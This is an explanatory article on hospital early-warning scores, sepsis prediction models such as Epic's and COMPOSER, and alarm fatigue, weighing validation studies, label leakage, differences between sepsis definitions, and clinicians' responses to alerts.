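NEWS works well when an illness quickly disturbs breathing, temperature or alertness. A blocked coronary artery may leave all of these normal for hours, and staff may find it only because the patient reports chest pain, or because a heart tracing or blood test is abnormal. Lowering the alert threshold would not fix this, because the unflagged patients' highest scores were typically only 2 or 3, and an alert at that level would include a large share of the ward.

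Staff already knew about some of the patients with high totals. Among patients whose last day the team could compare with the two days before it, just over half had a total that was unchanged or had fallen. Torvik and colleagues estimate that the score could have alerted staff to a recent change in at most 31% of the transfers.

The hospital's wards recorded more than 12,000 totals of 5 or higher in a year, across 18% of admissions. On the ward for lung disease, cancer and blood disorders, a quarter of all totals were that high, compared with 4% on the ward for orthopaedic and ear, nose and throat surgery. A rule that requires an urgent review at 5 therefore calls for reviews far more often on the first ward than on the second.

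It is still uncertain whether patients do better when a hospital adopts NEWS. Scott and colleagues pooled eleven studies and found 21% lower odds of death with the score. Most of these studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced NEWS, so other improvements over the same period could have made NEWS look more effective. Without the studies published only as conference abstracts, the reduction shrank to 9%, and the margin of error included the possibility of no effect. The one randomised trial, with 69,656 Belgian patients, found no difference in deaths.

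A comparison of English hospitals covering 13 million patients also found no difference in mortality, but its control hospitals used other warning scores, so it couldn't show whether having a score is better than having none. None of the studies in the review reported harm to patients.

A good score can also fail to help because nobody acts on it. Scott and colleagues cite research in which staff often did not follow the rules for calling help, and deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS with training or a response team. This is part of the case for a simple score. A nurse can calculate NEWS2 on paper in an ambulance or an unfamiliar hospital, without the patient's record, and a colleague elsewhere will know what a 7 means. The few readings it needs, which nurses already take, also provide a lot of information. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those with a first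 total of 0–4 died within 30 days, compared with 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more.

### A score that uses the nurse's worry

The best evidence that a warning score can save lives comes from the CONCERN trial, led by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses often notice a change in a patient's colour or mental state before the vital signs change. A worried nurse checks the patient more often. The trial's software uses nurses' charting to track how often and when they assess a patient, and updates the patient's risk score every hour.

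The researchers randomised 74 units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units that used the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death. The raw rates differ by 42%, so the smaller figure presumably comes from an analysis that adjusts for differences between the groups. Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with the score.

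Patients in the units with the score were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed fewer unexpected transfers among its aims. The increase and the lower death rate together suggest that doctors moved patients in time to help them, though the increase also means the benefit depended on available intensive-care beds.

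CONCERN is strong evidence that warning scores can help patients. It does not show that vital signs are enough to judge urgency, because it draws on nurses' behaviour, which carries information that the readings lack. A nurse who returns to a patient three times in an hour has seen something, and may know the diagnosis, the treatment and how the patient looked yesterday. The software gets this information only indirectly, through the extra visits.

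A risk score can help even when a nurse already suspects that a patient is getting worse, because everyone on the ward can see it on screen and the nurse can cite it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that colleagues rarely read the comments nurses leave in the record. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) adds that nurses have trouble justifying their worry to others when the vital signs have not changed.

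The result applies to a fairly narrow setting. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Veeva, excludes emergency departments and cancer wards, and staff knew which units had the score. The method also needs someone who watches the patient and can check more often when worried. A patient who sends a message from home has no such observer, even if they take their own blood pressure. Even on a ward, the signal depends on local habits, as it did with the missing measurements in Groenwold's simulation. If a hospital required nurses to check every patient hourly, or had too few nurses for extra visits, the charts would show much less about which patients worried them.

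## Why did some sepsis alerts fail and others help?

NEWS2 uses almost none of the medical record, whereas sepsis alerts often use diagnoses, laboratory results and medicines given. Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with it die in hospital or are discharged to hospice (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*). Antibiotics and fluids do more good the earlier they start. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

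Sepsis is often hard to recognise at the start, when a fever or a fast pulse could have many other causes. Software that checks every record every 15 minutes might therefore find patients whom busy staff have overlooked. But a correct alert does little good if the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. Much of the disagreement about these systems is over how many of their correct alerts identify patients in whom staff did not already suspect sepsis.

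### The test at Michigan

In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used electronic records made by Epic Systems. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, after developing it on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it through the day. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

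A team at one of them published an independent test in 2021, which the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so the PPV was 12%. The other 1,709 stays with sepsis had no alert, so sensitivity was 33%.

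Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients on time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that antibiotics counted as timely if given before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. By that standard, the model flagged 183 patients whose treatment was late. They made up 7% of everyone with sepsis, and about one in 38 of the patients with an alert. The count may slightly understate the model's value, because a patient who got antibiotics two hours after onset counts as treated on time, even if an earlier alert could have saved those two hours.

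Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the team had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward nurses and doctors would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already 33%. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the Michigan hospital also used the team's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

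Epic also made the fair point that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. For each of those patients, 37 others had an alert. By the reasoning used earlier for the fever messages, the alerts are worth having if reaching one late-treated patient outweighs 37 alerts without that benefit. A hospital might think so if each alert took a nurse one minute, but might not if each led to blood tests and antibiotics.

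The first version also performed poorly elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The alert appeared in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of hospitals. The model performed worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which is where a sepsis alert would be most useful.

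### What counts as sepsis, and when does it begin?

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic's developers defined sepsis. They counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed for it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss cases, although he does not think Epic's analysis was wrong given that definition. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

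Dutta and colleagues later measured how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran Epic's revised model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one health system and scored it against three common definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

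The software and patients were the same in every row, so a vendor could report an AUROC of 0.94 for the product, a critic could report 0.85, and both would be correct.

Two of these definitions, Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, also depend on what staff did, since a patient qualifies only after someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a septic patient, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and a software alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though hospitals bought the software to catch such patients.

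The start of sepsis is just as uncertain. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta and colleagues' test, at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before that point. Many alerts that counted as early may therefore have come after a doctor would have wanted to treat. But clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case than on a busy ward, so the true gap could be smaller.

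### Learning from what staff already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen. The doctor often starts antibiotics immediately too. Some hours later, the patient may meet the formal definition of sepsis. Software with access to the orders can predict this quite accurately, simply because the doctor already suspected it. Researchers call this label leakage.

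Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input. To find out how much the model depended on such clues, Kamran and colleagues calculated its accuracy over three periods, using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

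The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders was placed before the patient met the definition. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that she suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally" (quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

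Leakage explains only part of the fall. The record contains less information early in a stay, so prediction would be harder for any model. As a check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the definition was met to 0.51 before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, more than half of Epic's drop would have happened even without doctors' orders as inputs.

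The scoring method may also have made the last row look worse. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition five hours after admission, and most had their first sign of treatment before that. The other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours, and all of their scores apparently counted, so they had far longer to get a high one. This could explain why the AUROC was below 0.5.

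Doctors' suspicions show up in many records besides antibiotic orders. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A blood count ordered at three in the morning, for example, suggests more worry than one ordered at ten, which may be routine. A model trained on such records can do well by learning when doctors worry, but it may fail where routines differ, as the model in Groenwold's simulation did.

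Treatment can also mislead a model by changing the outcome it learns to predict. In a project on pneumonia deaths, one system learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real because, as *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, asthmatic patients with pneumonia got fast, aggressive treatment, which worked. The model had the diagnosis but no way to account for that treatment. The researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat outside hospital, so a hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatic patients home, away from the care that kept their risk low.

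The researchers spotted this rule because people could read it. Their neural networks predicted deaths more accurately, but nobody could easily check what the networks had learned, so the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose a simpler statistical model.

Software can still make good use of what staff do. The CONCERN score probably saved lives by using signs of nurses' worry, which the doctors may not yet share. An antibiotic order is different because the doctor who wrote it already suspects an infection.

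### More alerts from fewer patients

The number of alerts can change quickly, as it did in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after it, total daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, daily alerts passed 1,500. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university switched the alerts off in April 2020.

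Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose. The total must have risen because more patients with high scores arrived or because scores worsened among those already there. The study did not test whether the alerts were correct, and many may have been, since severe COVID-19 can also cause organ failure. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat viruses.

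Checking the AUROC alone might not have revealed any problem. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite the large difference in alerts. A model can still rank sicker patients above healthier ones when many more patients cross a fixed alert threshold.

### How good is the revised model?

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, which is the one the 2021 results describe.

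*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each retrained it. For each system, the study used the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
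| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first everywhere. On the same encounters, the first had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. At Michigan, the second version caught 60% of cases with a specificity of 83%, while the first had caught 33% with about the same specificity in the 2021 test. The two tests defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.

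Most alerts were still false, and the thresholds differed so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught. The model did best in the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, partly because those patients already have other serious illnesses.

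The last row matters most for triage. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless the patient has a blood count result, because early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour but had no blood count result. At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases. The AUROC of 0.82 does not include these patients, who became ill before the model had enough information to give a usable score.

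The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. But staff at these hospitals were already seeing the alerts, and an alert may have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the patient count as septic. In those cases, the alert would have helped make the model's prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that this effect was small.

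Dutta and colleagues avoided the complication by hiding the scores from staff. With Sepsis-3 as the definition, the AUROC stayed about as high when they counted only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. They still conclude that performance did not significantly worsen before clinicians recognised sepsis. That is hard to accept for lactate orders, which were the most common first sign of treatment in Kamran and colleagues' data. However, an AUROC of 0.75 is much better than chance, and the first version's was not at the equivalent stage.

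How well the model appears to perform also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score before sepsis or discharge. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this with a method closer to what staff experience. For every hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

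They tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted by patient, which is the usual method, but 0.62 when they counted by hour. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24. The results differ because the usual method counts a patient who triggers false alarms for three days and then develops sepsis as a single success.

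The figure of 0.62 may be too low for hospitals that retrain the model. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual scores from their retrained version, also looking eight hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, which is harder than ranking new arrivals against people who have been in hospital for a week. But every study found a low PPV. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts for every alert followed by sepsis within four hours.

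Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. None of these three studies measured whether the new model improved patients' outcomes.

### Alerts that may have saved lives

Two other systems have more encouraging results, although neither was tested in a randomised trial. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals, focusing on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had 3.3 percentage points lower mortality than the rest, after adjustment for how ill they were. They also had less organ failure and shorter hospital stays.

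All of these patients had an alert, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without the software. Patients did better when staff responded quickly, but there are several possible reasons. A ward with enough nurses probably does everything sooner, including confirming alerts. Clinicians may also confirm clear cases before puzzling ones, which are harder to treat. Adjusting for vital signs and laboratory results only partly accounts for these differences.

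*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced a sepsis alert system called COMPOSER. The study included 5,065 patients from the 705 days before and 1,152 from the 145 days after. In the second period, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. The researchers estimate that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths over five months.

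The raw drop in mortality was smaller, at 0.8 points from 10.3% before COMPOSER. The rest of the benefit comes from a statistical estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen, given the season, earlier trends and the mix of patients. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Both introduced the software at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months.

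A change in who counted as septic could also produce such a result. The hospitals recorded 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day afterwards. If alerts led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for milder infections, more people would meet the definition and a smaller share of them would die, even if the software saved nobody. The published figures imply about 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before and 0.75 after. However, patients in the two periods had similar organ function, lactate levels and other illnesses when sepsis began, which is evidence against this explanation. The second period also ran from December to April, when winter infections may have brought in more patients. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

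COMPOSER could plausibly have helped because its alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. In over half of cases the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner than patients in whom the nurse suspected no infection. Part of that difference must be due to the nurses' judgement, since they would call a doctor first for the patients who looked most ill. But that judgement is also an advantage, because the nurse can see the patient and add context that the software lacks before anyone starts treatment. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

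COMPOSER can also decline to give a score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it to label a case "indeterminate" when the data are faulty, incomplete or unlike anything in its training (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). Boussina and colleagues cite a 75% reduction in false alarms from this approach. It would not help with a patient who looks ordinary only because nobody has recorded their chemotherapy. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that adds a language model.

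Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is sparse. Boussina and colleagues mention a trial of another machine-learning system in 142 intensive-care patients, which found fewer deaths and shorter stays. They also describe a small, single-centre randomised project with Epic's first model, the one that had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. Patients whose care included the score spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

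The project took place in an emergency department, and the alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians. Both features may have mattered. Many emergency patients have just arrived and have not yet been treated, so a correct alert is more likely to be new information. A pharmacist who gets one can start preparing antibiotics.

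## How does alarm fatigue turn false alarms into missed patients?

An alert helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Alarm fatigue occurs when staff have received many alerts that did not matter and start responding to new ones more slowly or not at all. A false alarm from one bed can therefore harm the patient in another. A nurse who has hurried to bed 4 eleven times for nothing may finish what she is doing before she checks an alarm at bed 9.

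### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

The example of the thousand clinic messages showed that PPV falls as urgent cases become rarer. They are very rare in continuous monitoring, because the software checks each patient repeatedly and few checks coincide with an emergency. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a combination that none of the scores or sepsis models described so far achieves.

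| Checks that coincide with an emergency | True alarms per 100,000 checks | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

True alarms become scarce from one row to the next, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most checks in all three rows find nothing wrong.

Frequent checks add to the problem, since software that rescans the record every 15 minutes makes 96 checks a day. If each check of a stable patient had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 62% of stable patients would have at least one false alarm on any given day. In practice, the checks are far from independent. A patient whose usual readings lie outside the normal range may set off an alarm at almost every check, while another sets off none.

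### Sensitivity is only half of the result

The share of urgent patients whom a system helps depends on the staff as well as the detector:

patients helped = sensitivity × share of true alerts that staff act on

Suppose one detector catches 95% of urgent patients but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only half of its alerts. A second detector catches 80%, and staff act on 90% of its alerts. These response rates are illustrative.

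| Of 100 urgent patients | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, and staff act | 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 |
| Alert, but nobody acts | 47.5 | 8 |
| No alert | 5 | 20 |

The first detector would do better on any test of accuracy, but it helps about a third fewer patients than the second. It would help more patients than the second only if staff acted on more than 76% of its alerts.

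The calculation assumes that staff ignore true and false alerts equally often. A nurse who can tell at a glance which alerts are real can dismiss hundreds of false ones and still reach nearly every patient in danger, so a low response rate does not prove harm.

### What intensive-care alarms look like

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

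Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of these alarms, so a different month might have given a different percentage. Many true alarms did not matter either. The monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the 168 runs, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

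Some of the false alarms occurred because the monitor did not use information it had. In 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one of the seven available channels. Others occurred because the monitor lacked context about the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that staff already knew about. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

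Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. The main evidence of harm to patients is case reports. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. It describes a 60-year-old man with a head injury whose monitor signalled a rising heart rate and falling oxygen. Staff responded an hour later, when another alarm indicated that he had stopped breathing.

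The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. The factors it does count include alarms that someone had wrongly turned off (36 events), absent or inadequate alarm systems (30) and alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25). Fatigue may explain why people turn alarms off, but staff would miss alarms they could not hear even without fatigue. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the figures don't measure how often they happen.

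### Do clinicians dismiss the right alerts?

Prescribing software logs each response to a warning, so drug alerts provide better evidence of what clinicians dismiss. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined 38,409 alerts for very severe drug interactions at a Belgian hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, even though each override required a typed reason and a password.

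Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of them. Half of all the alerts were about patients prescribed two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding when combined. The software searched seven days either side of a prescription, so it raised an alert whenever a doctor switched a patient from one anticoagulant to another. Pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides of these anticoagulant alerts and found 88 in which the patient did have both prescriptions at once. When they pointed this out, the doctors accepted the advice in all 88 cases, which suggests that they had dismissed a correct warning by mistake.

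Override rates alone are therefore a poor measure of fatigue. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covered American primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts they received. Reviewers then sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, and judged nearly a third inappropriate. Some of these overrides allowed prescriptions that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

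### Too many alerts, or the same one too often?

Alarm fatigue could arise from cognitive overload or desensitisation. Under cognitive overload, a clinician receives more alerts than they can attend to. Under desensitisation, an alert loses its effect as the clinician is repeatedly exposed to it. A hospital could reduce overload by sending fewer alerts, and could counter desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

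*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Some were drug alerts, and the rest were reminders about care such as vaccines and diabetes tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

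If the 30% drop were causal and the same for each added reminder, a second reminder would raise the number a clinician accepts per visit by 40%, since 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A third would raise it by another 5%, and a fourth would lower it by 7%. The median clinician in the study got 3.2 reminders per visit, which is about the point where one more would lower the number accepted.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccine reminder showed this pattern, probably because many patients had got the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. An earlier study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

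The evidence for overload is also observational. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders, and perhaps more that do not suit the patient. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses but did not check which overrides were correct. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats, which could reflect fatigue or a sound judgement that still applied. An influential earlier review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

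Strong evidence shows that most alarms are false or unimportant. Research in other settings shows that people respond less to unreliable alarms, and Ancker and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The evidence linking alarm fatigue to patient harm is much weaker. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues found only 13 studies to review for *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, and the physical effects they describe were self-reported by nurses. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many patients alarm fatigue kills.

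### Why a higher threshold moves the harm

Suppose two patients both have a pulse of 125 and the alarm limit is 120. One has had atrial fibrillation for years, and 125 is ordinary for him. The other usually has a pulse of 64 and is bleeding internally. A monitor that has only the current pulse must raise an alarm for both or for neither. Raising the limit to 130 would stop the first patient's false alarms, but it would also stop the alarm for the patient who is bleeding.

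The earlier formula shows the same trade-off for a whole ward. Suppose the hospital raises the second detector's threshold until it catches only 50% of urgent patients, and staff, now rarely disturbed, act on 95% of its alerts. Then 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5 of every hundred urgent patients get help, the same number as with the noisy first detector, but 50 now have no alert at all. Misses without an alert are also harder to discover. The Belgian pharmacists could find 88 dangerous prescriptions because each had left an overridden alert to review.

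If the monitor had a record of each patient's usual pulse, it could silence the first patient's alarms and keep the second's. The same applies to drug alerts. Van De Sijpe and colleagues attribute many of their false alerts for heart-rhythm risk to software that did not use the patient's heart tracing. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy warnings about drugs the patient has taken safely, according to the record.

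Clinicians can respond better to more specific alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them clear the drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The published counts imply that they accepted 96% when the patient had no earlier painkiller of this type on record, but only 40% when the patient did. Perhaps many reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated such a drug could take it again. The genetic result does not include that history. The study did not compare these alerts with ordinary ones.

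Context from the wrong part of the record can also cause false alarms. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert that fired for any diagnosis such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, regardless of the reason for the current admission.

### Fewer alerts, delays and personal limits

Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers and interrupt staff only for the most serious. The Belgian hospital did this, and staff still overrode 88.2% of its top-tier alerts. The tiers ranked drug pairs by how dangerous they can be, which does not show whether a particular patient is in danger.

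The best evidence for cutting alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units. The units switched to software that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from an American association of nurse leaders. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so there the trial compared selective alerts with none, and reduced alert fatigue cannot explain the whole effect.

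A short delay can remove alarms for problems that correct themselves. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting 15 seconds instead of five before an alarm would prevent 70% of them, but the estimate comes from old recordings and does not cover what would happen to patients. In their own data, sounding an alarm only after ten seconds of ventricular tachycardia would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms and kept the 12 dangerous ones. They consider a 30-second delay too extreme because all 12 episodes that lasted that long were cardiac arrests.

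Staff can also set alarm limits for each patient. For the man with 211 alarms an hour, Drew and colleagues say the nurse could have raised the heart-rate limit to 150 and made the atrial fibrillation alarm a silent message. The new limit would become unsafe once treatment slowed his heart to 90, because a later jump to 140 would not set off the alarm. They therefore suggest that the monitor prompt the nurse to raise the limit and later to restore it. Busy nurses often forget to update limits as patients change, and only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on.

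### Nurses who read the chart before calling the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sends its software's alerts to specially trained remote nurses instead of ward staff, who do not see the risk scores. The software, Advance Alert Monitor, calculates each patient's score every hour from vital signs, laboratory tests, other illnesses, length of stay and the patient's wishes about resuscitation. It sends an alert when the patient's estimated risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours is at least 8%. The remote nurse reads the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurse then checks that the follow-up happens.

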